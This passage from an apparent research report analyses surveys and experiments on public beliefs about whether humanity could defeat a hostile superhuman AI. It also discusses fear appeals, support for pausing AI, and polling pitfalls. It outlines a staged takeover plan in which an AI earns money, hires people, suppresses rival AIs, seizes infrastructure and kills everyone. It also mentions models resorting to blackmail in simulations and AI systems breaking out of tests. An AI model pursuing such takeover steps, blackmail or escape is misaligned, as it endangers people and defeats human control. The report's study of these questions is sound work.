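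People who are afraid of AI often mention *The Terminator*, even though the humans win. They may remember the robot and forget the war. But someone could also expect exactly this ending and still be terrified, because Skynet's war kills most of humanity before the survivors defeat it. The formula used in this report misses this case because it counts a catastrophe only if resistance fails. Someone who expects victory after so many deaths isn't strictly hopeless about resistance, but is unlikely to sound optimistic in a poll.

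### Does fiction cause the fear?

If people say that AI frightens them and mention *The Terminator*, the film may have caused the fear, or they may have been afraid already and named a familiar example. A link between watching science fiction and fearing AI wouldn't show which explanation is right, because people choose what they watch. A better test is to randomly assign people to watch either a film about a hostile machine or something unrelated, then ask both groups the same questions. But this would measure only the short-term effect of one film, whereas most people have been seeing these images since childhood.

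The press archives offer some evidence that a frightening image can spread without the fear. In February 1946 the Los Alamos Times called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" and meant it as praise. The newspaper was impressed that the machine did in one step calculations that would take a human brain countless days, and that it didn't make human mistakes.

Fast and Horvitz's data give mixed evidence on whether fiction drove the fear of losing control. Of the periods they compared, the early 1990s had the strongest link between AI articles and the newspaper's keyword "science fiction", long before the fear became common. That counts a little against the idea. But the share of AI articles dealing with AI in fiction grew over the thirty years. The count of fears cannot help decide the question, because the workers' instructions defined loss of control by naming films.

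Fiction and expert opinion are also hard to treat as rival sources, since each has borrowed from the other. Turing cited *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control. I. J. Good, another founding figure who worried about this, advised Stanley Kubrick on computers for *2001*. A person who pictures HAL when asked about AI is therefore drawing on a film that a specialist with the same worry helped to make.

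## Experiments and step-by-step polls: which parts of the argument people accept

In September 2016, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, how likely a hostile superintelligence would be to defeat humans, which the representative polls did not ask. He mainly wanted to know whether essays could persuade people to worry about AI, so he also asked about other steps in the argument.

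Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays warned about AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation. Participants rated each claim from 1 to 10 after reading, and about half also did so beforehand.

| Claim | Average before | Average after |
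|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Even before reading an essay, participants rated the last claim, F (that resistance would fail), as more likely than H (that the machine would turn hostile) or the arrival of human-level AI this century. If 1 means impossible and 10 means certain, its rating of 6.8 converts to a probability of (6.8 − 1)/9, or about 64%. That is between Carlsmith's 40% for the most similar step and the 90% or more that MIRI's position implies. People don't use rating scales that neatly, though, so the order of the claims is more reliable than the conversion.

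People most doubted the specialists' premise about speed, that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within a year. The essays raised the rating of this claim by 0.4, the rating of F by 0.3, and general concern about AI by about half a point. A month later, about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained. Alexander suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised their ratings for every step. If he is right, the small rise in F doesn't show that anyone reconsidered who would win.

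The respondents were more familiar with the debate about AI risk than typical members of the public. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% had at least a pretty good knowledge of it. Those who knew less tended to consider AI less important, so a general sample might well have given lower ratings.

A reader found four people in the published data who gave 10 out of 10 to human-level AI within a century, to hostility and to human defeat, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. These answers may be consistent. According to a reader's comment on Alexander's *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016), the question about hostility asked people to assume "no particular efforts to avert this", and the four may have expected someone to make those efforts.

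### A simple plan, one stage at a time

In 2023 a blogger who writes about AI split F into stages. He asked his Twitter followers to assume that a superhuman AI was loose on the internet, could copy itself and wanted everyone dead. To avoid the objection that such stories rely on magic, he stipulated that it couldn't improve itself or invent anything fundamentally new.

The AI's plan was deliberately unimaginative. The AI would earn money, pay people to do things for it, stop any other superhuman AI from existing, gather power until it could take control, automate the infrastructure and then kill everyone. For each stage, his followers said whether it would work, assuming all the earlier stages had succeeded.

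Most of these followers accepted that the AI could make money and hire people. They most doubted that it could stop its rivals, and slightly more of them expected the plan to fail at that stage than to succeed. If rival AIs survive, they can fight back, possibly on the side of humans. Many of the followers therefore seem to have thought of the critics' argument that defenders would have AI too, although none of the printed free-text answers mentions it.

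A sizeable minority also rejected the later stages, apparently the same people each time. They doubted that people would fail to shut the AI down, and some doubted that it could kill everyone even if it controlled the world and ran its own infrastructure. That last doubt is hard to defend if the AI has succeeded at the earlier stages. Carlsmith warned that people struggle to assume that earlier steps have happened, and these followers seem to have had that difficulty. Some probably never accepted that the AI was more capable than people.

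More followers expected the AI's plan to fail than to work, whereas Slate Star Codex's readers leaned towards human defeat. Both audiences were unusually interested in AI, so the questions probably explain much of the difference. Alexander didn't say what the AI could do or how it would win. The blogger removed the AI's most alarming abilities and gave his followers a plan they could criticise. He later worried that this had been a mistake, because a limited machine with a simple plan makes people think of a film in which the underdogs win.

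Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict the outcome without predicting the moves, as they can with a chess program. Future pollsters asking about F can take that approach and ask only about the outcome, or they can describe the moves. Neither wording is neutral, and the first will probably elicit more hopelessness.

### Can humans turn it off?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked people much closer to the general public to respond to a statement about the off switch. Between January and May 2026, they recruited US residents on Prolific and excluded anyone who had a degree in computing or had taken a course on AI. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, affects how people see it.

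Participants answered a set of questions about AI, read one of five randomly assigned packets of articles, took a short comprehension test and answered a second set of questions. Each packet was seven or eight pages long. After removing people who did badly on the test, the researchers had 815 responses. Two packets were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. In each pair, one version used human-like wording and the other did not. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

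The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", went to 97 of the 815. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper article about the warnings AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave when he left Google, and Anthropic's report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

Participants rated three statements about losing control before the reading and three different ones afterwards, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

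| Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|
| AI systems can influence people's opinions and decisions | AI systems may increasingly act in ways that nobody fully understands |
| Humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions | Future AI systems may become harmful in ways that humans can't control |
| More advanced AI systems may be harder for humans to override | Humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems |

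The researchers told participants to consider only the AI system's behaviour, not what its developers or operators intended. Few pollsters give this instruction, which excludes much of the worry about human misuse that makes pollsters' figures on extinction so hard to interpret.

| Packet | Readers | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
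| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| AI catastrophe | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 |

The scale probably runs from 0 to 4, with 3 meaning "agree". On a 1–5 scale, an average of 3.2 would mean people were almost neutral about whether AI can influence opinions and whether humans may rely on it too much, which is hard to believe. If the scale is 0–4, people already agreed before the experiment that AI could weaken human control.

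Hou and colleagues judged changes like these with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if reading changes people's views, divided by the probability if it doesn't. The researchers treated values between ⅓ and 3 as inconclusive.

For the catastrophe packet, the factor for loss of control was 0.68, which is inconclusive, but other views clearly changed. The average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 (a factor of about 147,000), and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85 (a factor of 37). The drop in confidence is relevant to F because the critics' case depends partly on people catching a dangerous system early. But the questions about testing ranged from hacking to false statements, so the answers don't show what people thought about a machine that hides its aims.

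The inconclusive result for loss of control does not show that the warnings left people unmoved. Average agreement fell in all five groups, including the group that had just read about catastrophe. Those articles are unlikely to have reassured anyone, so the simplest explanation is that the second set of statements was harder to accept. Many people will agree that humans may rely too much on AI without agreeing that nobody will be able to turn it off.

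Comparing the groups is more informative, because they all answered the same statements after reading. Their scores were almost equal at the start. Afterwards, people who had read about catastrophe scored about 0.6 higher than those who had read about recommendation systems and about 0.2 higher than those who had read about language models. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the first gap is far too large to be due to chance, while the second is borderline. The warnings therefore probably did make people more willing to accept the idea of a loss of control, at least compared with reading about recommendation systems.

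The texts about language models may also have had an effect. One was about how nobody fully understands how such models work, which is nearly the same as the first statement people saw after reading. People who had read about recommendation systems may have found it odd to worry about turning one off.

The researchers report only the average of the three statements, so we can't tell how many people agreed that humans might be unable to turn AI off. An average of 2.5 could mean that people agreed with the first two statements (3 each) and leaned towards disagreeing with the third (1.5). The word "may" also makes the third statement easy to accept, because someone can agree that AI may become impossible to turn off and still think it very unlikely.

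Describing AI in human-like terms made little or no difference. With results for both technologies combined, the answers on loss of control were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. For language models alone, the result was inconclusive. A single session also can't show what effect years of reading that AI "wants" things might have. Still, an article's content seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human-like terms.

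### Ten arguments and one about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans to test whether some arguments persuade people more than others. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes the survey in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). Grace and Young call it "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful error checking.

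The 570 people took part in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Each person first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said how compelling it was and estimated the probability again. One argument was a dummy, presented as showing that AI might threaten humanity but containing only a case that AI might contribute a great deal to music.

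Participants' first estimates had a median of 11%, but some much higher figures raised the average to 24%. The question assumes that someone builds very advanced AI, which removes most of the doubt about B but leaves the doubt about H and F.

A person who says 11% might think the machine would probably stay friendly or people would probably beat it. A few respondents may also have been thinking of disasters people cause with AI.

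In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates after reading an argument, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments, which is a very small effect. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 20% to 15% among 500 people would happen about one time in fifteen.

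Some of this movement came from how participants entered their estimates, not from a change of mind. They used a slider, a text box or buttons for ranges such as 5–25%. People who used the slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice without remembering it. People who used the buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Two of the buttons were for less than 1% and for 1–5%, and Young thinks offering them made low answers seem more acceptable. Any single figure for the public's p(doom) therefore depends a good deal on how people enter it.

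Counterarguments made a bigger difference. In the first round, each argument came with some objections, and of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. The sample was small, but a split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be luck. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. One reader suggested giving a reply after each objection, to see whether people were weighing the objections or merely reacting to their presence.

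The arguments themselves appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). The three that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand:

- People who gain enormous power through AI may use it to create a future that most others would consider terrible.
- AI may speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them within more people's reach.
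- Events may happen so fast that people no longer have time to make meaningful choices.

Three arguments that AI itself would take over came next. According to the "second species" argument, humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI that surpassed humans at both would dominate humans. Another argument was about highly capable AI systems pursuing harmful goals, and the third was about people handing decisions over to AI because it makes better ones.

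The second-species argument is the closest in the survey to a pure argument for F, and it persuaded people less than the arguments about human failings did. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people worry about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting for itself. But people may still accept F, because someone who already assumes a smarter species would win has no reason to raise their estimate after reading the argument.

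The ranking is also very uncertain. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one, and only about 16 of them changed their estimates. The dummy argument about music ranked third for how compelling people found it but third from last at raising estimates, which makes the ratings of how compelling the arguments were look almost worthless. When AI Impacts reposted *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on the forum LessWrong, a reader offered the kinder explanation that it's a perfectly good argument for AI contributing to music. People may have rated the reasoning without asking whether it had anything to do with danger.

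The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It was that experts often see a serious chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with about 5% given as an example. Readers of the LessWrong version noticed that most participants had already given a higher figure. Someone who has just said 20% has good reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%. Campaigners who cite such estimates to alarm the public may be reassuring some people instead.

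### An audience that heard the whole case

A long, live presentation of the case to an already worried audience had a larger effect than any of these texts. In March 2026, Nate Soares talked about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

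Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies developing AI proceed largely without outside interference. This condition mostly rules out governments preventing such an outcome. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them.

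In the AI Impacts survey, three-quarters of the people who changed their estimates after reading an argument with objections lowered them. At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as it came up, which is roughly what the AI Impacts survey's reader had proposed. But the audiences and formats also differed in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, although two people are too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have taken more from the objections. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human goals, which is a reason to doubt H but has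 little to do with F.

This audience's answers give a more useful minimum for F, the chance that resistance fails, than the national polls do. The audience had just spent an hour on the danger from superhuman AI, so they probably had such a machine in mind. Afterwards, 65% put the risk at 40% or more. Anyone who did so because they expected a hostile machine must, to be consistent, also put F at 40% or more.

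People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are not typical. Before it began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts survey and 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote it, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The result shows that a sympathetic audience can become more pessimistic in an hour, but it is weak evidence of how other audiences would respond to the same talk.

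### Where people's doubts lie

As far as these samples allow a conclusion, lay people doubt that superhuman AI is possible more than they doubt that it would win against humans. Only a minority of leogao's respondents thought superhuman AI would ever be possible. In each of Hou and colleagues' groups, only 35% to 40% of the participants who had an opinion expected AI to manage treatment at least as well as human doctors within 10 to 20 years, which is a much lower bar than outperforming humans at nearly everything.

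Doubts about B can't fully explain the low estimates, because the AI Impacts question assumed very advanced AI and the median answer was still only 11%. Suppose someone who gave that answer was thinking only of a hostile machine and agreed with Slate Star Codex's readers that it would have about a 64% chance of winning. That person would have to put the chance of the machine turning hostile at 0.11/0.64, or about 17%. Someone who was sure it would turn hostile would instead have to put its chance of winning at 11%.

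The first combination seems more likely for most people. Far more of Rethink Priorities' sceptics denied that AI would turn on people than mentioned an off switch. Slate Star Codex readers also rated hostility as less likely than defeat. The main evidence against this comes from the Twitter followers, who accepted that the AI would be hostile but still expected its plan to fail, mainly because other AIs would get in the way.

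## Whether hopelessness leads to resignation or to support for prevention

Someone who believes that nobody could stop a hostile superhuman AI might decide that worrying is pointless, or might insist that nobody build one. Specialists who think humans would lose to such an AI also disagree about how to respond. MIRI campaigns for a halt to its development, but in 2014 Bostrom thought a halt was unachievable.

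Suppose a policy lowers the chance that someone builds superhuman AI, P(B), by an amount ΔB and changes nothing else. The chance of catastrophe then falls by:

ΔB × P(H given B) × P(F given B and H)

If the machine would have a 50% chance of turning hostile, a policy that cuts P(B) from 80% to 60% removes 9 percentage points of risk for someone who thinks resistance has a 90% chance of failing. It removes only 1 point for someone who puts that chance at 10%. Hopelessness about resistance is therefore a good reason to want prevention. But if someone thinks no policy could change P(B), ΔB is zero, and prevention is worthless to them whatever they think about resistance.

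So it would make sense for people to give up if they were hopeless about both resistance and prevention. Few people make this calculation, but psychologists who study fear have reached a similar conclusion.

### Fear and the belief that something would work

Health campaigners often try to frighten people into changing their behaviour, for example with pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. This works sometimes, but people can also ignore the message. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why.

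According to the model, people who hear about a danger judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy). If threat and efficacy both seem high, people try to control the danger, so a smoker might quit. If the threat seems high and efficacy low, they try to control their fear instead. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, explains that such people distance themselves emotionally from the risk or deny it.

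Researchers disagree about how well frightening messages work, but they agree much more that it helps to tell people how they can deal with a threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) in support of this. They are good evidence that efficacy matters, but they don't show that frightened people without it will always turn away from the threat.

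The model needs some adapting for AI because preventing superhuman AI, unlike quitting smoking, requires people to act together. A person might think that humans couldn't defeat a hostile machine, that a treaty could keep companies from building one, and that nothing they did would make a treaty more likely. Under the model, we would expect people who doubt that humans could win to be resigned mainly if they also doubt that a treaty would work or that they could help bring one about.

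Fear control would also make hopelessness harder to measure. If people who feel helpless play down the danger, some of them will tell pollsters that AI is no threat, and pollsters will count them as unworried. Other sceptics probably do believe that AI is harmless, such as the respondent who thought so because Siri couldn't take down a text message.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear war is the closest case that psychologists have studied at length. Susan Fiske reviewed the research in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). The typical American in these studies expected to die in a nuclear war, seldom worried about one and supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers. Most did nothing to bring one about. Those who campaigned tended to believe that citizens could influence policy and that nuclear war was preventable.

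In this case, people supported prevention even when they felt hopeless about surviving the disaster. Hopelessness didn't lead them to campaign, though, and whether they acted seems to have depended more on their belief in political action. That fits Witte's model fairly well, although joining a campaign may also make people more confident that campaigning works.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities by the 1980s, so nobody doubted that they existed or could kill people, but many people still doubt that superhuman AI is possible. Hardly anyone expected to gain from a nuclear war, whereas 67% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A nuclear freeze also required only two governments to agree, while a halt to AI would have to bind companies in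 several countries.

These differences should make support for prevention weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, yet support is strong. The gap between opinion and action seems likely to carry over to AI. Jain found that nearly all the voters who expected extinction from AI left it out of their top two issues, which looks much like the behaviour Fiske described.

### How much prevention people want

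In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, 55% thought slowing down AI would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and about a third chose neither answer. In an October poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

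About 8 in 10 respondents to the AP-NORC poll also said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only half did about promoting innovation. Respondents could rate every goal as important, though, so they didn't have to say what they would give up for human control.

The summer's news about AI systems breaking out of their tests may have had little effect on these answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 63%, for February. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, so the two polls aren't strictly comparable.

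Wanting to slow AI down is a weak form of prevention. For someone who thinks humans would lose to a superhuman AI, a five-year delay helps little unless people use the time to make it safe. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, partly because they wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause.

Support tends to be higher when the question is about superhuman AI in particular. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI at least until it is proven safe and controllable, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. On a separate question about advanced AI in general, 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated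 development. Many people must have supported both, although they are different policies. Respondents had first rated lists of benefits and risks, including the risk of human extinction, which may have raised the figures somewhat.

A newer poll also asked voters to suppose that someone had built the machine. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it if it were built. The poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted it at the end of September and appears to have paid for it. The same firm ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns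 for limits on advanced AI. (A larger share, 75%, told leogao's pollster that building superintelligence was a bad idea.)

The 61% is the closest thing to a national figure for hopelessness. The question was about what would happen to human control if the machine existed, which rules out B. But the figure still combines H and F, and it also covers gradual loss of control. A voter who thinks the machine would run everything benevolently could give the same answer as one who expects humans to lose a war against it.

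### Expecting it anyway

Many of the Future of Life Institute's respondents who expected superhuman AI to be developed still supported a pause, which would be unlikely if that expectation made people give up on prevention. 67% expected superhuman AI and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI, so at least 31% of the sample must have held both views (67 + 64 − 100). That is at least 46% of those who expected superhuman AI (31 out of 67). By the same arithmetic, at least 60% of those who expected it wanted slow, heavily regulated development. These are the lowest figures the totals allow, so the true ones are probably higher.

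The survey also tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do, and the results for high, moderate and low scorers follow the same pattern.

| Test score | Share of sample | Expect superhuman AI | Expect something to prevent it | See loss of control as a good reason not to develop it | See extinction as a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 77% | 15% | 77% | 79% |
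| Moderate | 61% | 66% | 24% | 66% | 65% |
| Low | 15% | 54% | 31% | 52% | 48% |

People who knew more about AI were more likely to expect a superhuman version and to count its dangers as reasons against building it. They also supported regulation more strongly. If believing that superhuman AI is inevitable made people resigned, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

Part of this pattern may only reflect how carefully people answered, because those who pay little attention to a survey may do badly on its test and give lukewarm answers to everything else. Low scorers were also less likely to think curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI (68%, compared with 91% of high scorers).

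People who *said* they had advanced or expert knowledge were more doubtful that superhuman AI would arrive, and less interested in restricting it, than people who did well on the test. Of those claiming such knowledge, 59% expected superhuman AI, 36% expected something to prevent it, and 46% supported unrestricted development. This is also the opposite of what resignation would produce, though some of these people work in the industry and have other reasons to oppose restrictions.

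People who expect superhuman AI may not think it inevitable, since they could expect companies to build it under present policies but believe that a new law would stop them. An Ipsos poll from March 2026, summarised by the consumer group Public Citizen, comes a little closer to measuring acceptance. In that poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance. At least 42% must have held both views, which suggests that they want AI to slow down but are preparing for it to keep advancing.

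Many people also doubt that the government can do much. A poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a result similar to those of polls since 2023. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, but many of them still wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Even if everyone else in the poll wanted this, about half of those who trusted neither party must have wanted it too.

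### What resignation sounds like

AP interviewed a few Americans for its article on the poll. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to that. He didn't know how things would turn out. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, adding that AI was going to evolve.

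Theusch has low self-efficacy in Witte's sense, because he can't see anything he could do himself. It is less clear whether he thinks resistance would fail. He was talking about how AI will develop, and his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. He may also think that a government could control AI even though a truck driver can't.

Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, also said that once the ball is rolling, AI "progresses fast on its own", but the speed didn't really bother her. She did worry that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections. She seems to accept that AI will keep advancing and doesn't seem to feel especially threatened by it, so she may have little fear to control.

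Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old teacher in Utah, thought politicians in Washington did little for anyone but themselves. She still wanted regulation, and said of protecting children, teenagers and privacy, "we need to try to do something". On a simple reading of Witte's model, someone with so little confidence in the people who would have to act would tend to tune out. Perhaps her anger kept her from doing so. Three people chosen by reporters can't show which reaction is most common, but they show that doubt about who could control AI can go with either helplessness or a demand for action.

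Despair is more obvious in the comments on Live Science's reader poll. The reader who wrote that it was too late also thanked God that she was old and wouldn't live to see the catastrophe. Most commenters agreed with her, yet 76% of those who voted chose to stop or delay AI. Commenters and voters may be different people, since only some voters leave comments. But the poll question was about what humanity *should* do, and someone can think that humanity should stop but expect that it won't.

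One commenter saw little hope of halting AI but still supported some kinds of prevention. They called AI an international arms race and wrote, "There's not a good way to stop it," yet thought safeguards were necessary. When another reader suggested heavy taxes on closed AI models and on training large ones, the commenter called these good ideas and said it would be better to make existing AI more usable than to pursue human-level systems.

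### Evidence from the same people

The best test of the two predictions would compare the policy views of people who think resistance would fail with those of people who don't. No study seems to have published that comparison. Bryson Gillette asked the same voters about human control and about building superintelligence, but the totals Mousicos reports fit almost any relationship between the answers. Among the 61% who expected little or no human control, the share who opposed building superintelligence could be anywhere from 31% to 95%.

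When large majorities hold each of two views, the totals show that many people must hold both. In September 2026, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 59% must therefore have held both views, which is about four-fifths of those who were concerned. Few of the people who fear for human survival can have given up on rules altogether. But safety standards are easy to support, and being concerned about survival is far from being certain that humanity will lose.

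Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) provides a direct comparison for general pessimism. It covers 1,330 US adults interviewed in February and March and breaks down their views on regulation by the effect they expected AI to have.

| Expected effect of AI | People | Government has done too little to regulate AI | About the right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
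| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

The last row shows no drop in the share who wanted more regulation, so deep pessimism does not seem to have made people give up on it. Support levels off between the two most pessimistic groups, whose four-point difference could easily be chance given their size. The share who thought the government had done too much doubled to 12%, or about 35 people. They may distrust the government as much as they distrust AI.

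Party affiliation explains some of the pattern if Democrats are also more pessimistic, because 77% of Democrats wanted more regulation, compared with 53% of Republicans. Pessimism in this survey was about AI's overall effect, including its effect on jobs and schools. People who expect AI to ruin the job market may have no view on whether humans could defeat it.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a US survey study, has evidence on the other half of Witte's model. People who had more trust in the government's power to regulate were more likely to support regulating AI, as were people who had less trust in AI companies and in the technology. The model predicts this if trust in that power means believing that regulation would work. People who favor regulation for other reasons may also convince themselves that it works.

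Together with the Fox News result, this suggests that doubts about the government reduce support for regulation but don't come close to eliminating it. However, telling a pollster that there should be more regulation takes almost no effort. Fiske's Americans, for example, would have looked like committed opponents of nuclear weapons in a poll about a freeze. Witte's model is about what people do, so resignation would show up in whether they follow the news about AI, write to their representatives or change their vote.

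An experiment could test the two predictions against each other. Researchers could give one random group an argument that humans would lose to a superhuman AI, give another the same argument with an explanation of how governments could stop anyone from building one, and give a third an unrelated text. They would then ask about support for prevention and invite everyone to take some action, such as signing a petition. If Witte is right, people who read only about defeat should be more likely than those who also read about prevention to play down the danger or not sign the petition.

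## What these methods can and cannot show

Superhuman AI doesn't exist, and many poll respondents have never thought about it, but people usually answer questions about it anyway. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up. A third of them gave a firm opinion, according to University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). HuffPost reports that in one of his experiments, the share with an opinion fell from 24% to 4% once people could say they hadn't thought much about the issue.

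People also give opinions on real but obscure topics. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes experiments in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two bills that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion, but 10% or fewer did when "no opinion" was one of the choices.

A hostile AI is a more familiar idea than those bills, because most people have seen a film about one. But Bishop thought that people who make up an opinion take cues from the question, and in a question about a hostile superintelligence most of those cues suggest danger. On the other hand, Schuman and Presser found that removing people without an opinion usually made little difference to the balance among the rest. If that holds here, polls without a "no opinion" option may get the balance about right but exaggerate how many people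 have a view. For example, if 60% of respondents say humans would lose but a quarter of the sample has no real opinion, only about 45% of the sample really holds that view.

### Refusing the assumption

A question about F, the chance that resistance fails, works only if people are willing to suppose that a hostile superhuman AI exists, and some aren't. When leogao asked people whether they would like to live forever, their main objections were overpopulation and inequality. But telling respondents to assume that both problems were solved barely changed the results. Either people didn't accept the assumption or those weren't their real objections.

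Specialists can also be reluctant to answer survey questions about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. He objected that researchers had to assume in some questions that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, and he thought almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions didn't explain how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do.

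Dietterich's objection is a good reason not to report such answers as forecasts, but the assumption is still needed to separate F from doubts about whether the machine will exist. Van Erven's complaint is easier to address because a pollster can describe the machine.

People who ignore the assumption may look more confident than they are. Only 35% of leogao's respondents thought superhuman AI would ever be possible. If half of the other 65% answered a question about F by saying that humans would win, because they don't believe the machine could exist, about a third of the sample would seem confident of winning without having imagined the fight.

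### Wording and lists

People also tend to agree with statements they are given. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% did. Another group was given the reverse statement, that social conditions were more to blame. If wording made no difference, 59.6% should have disagreed, but only 43.2% did. Hou and colleagues used the same agree-or-disagree format for their statement that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI, so some of the agreement they recorded may have come from this tendency.

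People can answer two versions of a question differently even when both have the same logical meaning. In a 1941 study described in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, far more people said the United States shouldn't "allow" public speeches against democracy than said it should "forbid" them. Asking whether "humans would lose" could likewise get different answers from asking whether "the AI would win."

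Asking for a number doesn't avoid the problem. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which interviewers asked people whether their family income was more than a given amount, starting at $5,000 and working up with one group, and starting at $25,000 and working down with another. In the first group 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the second. The order of the amounts affected what people reported even about their own household, so it is hardly surprising that AI Impacts got different estimates of extinction risk from sliders and buttons.

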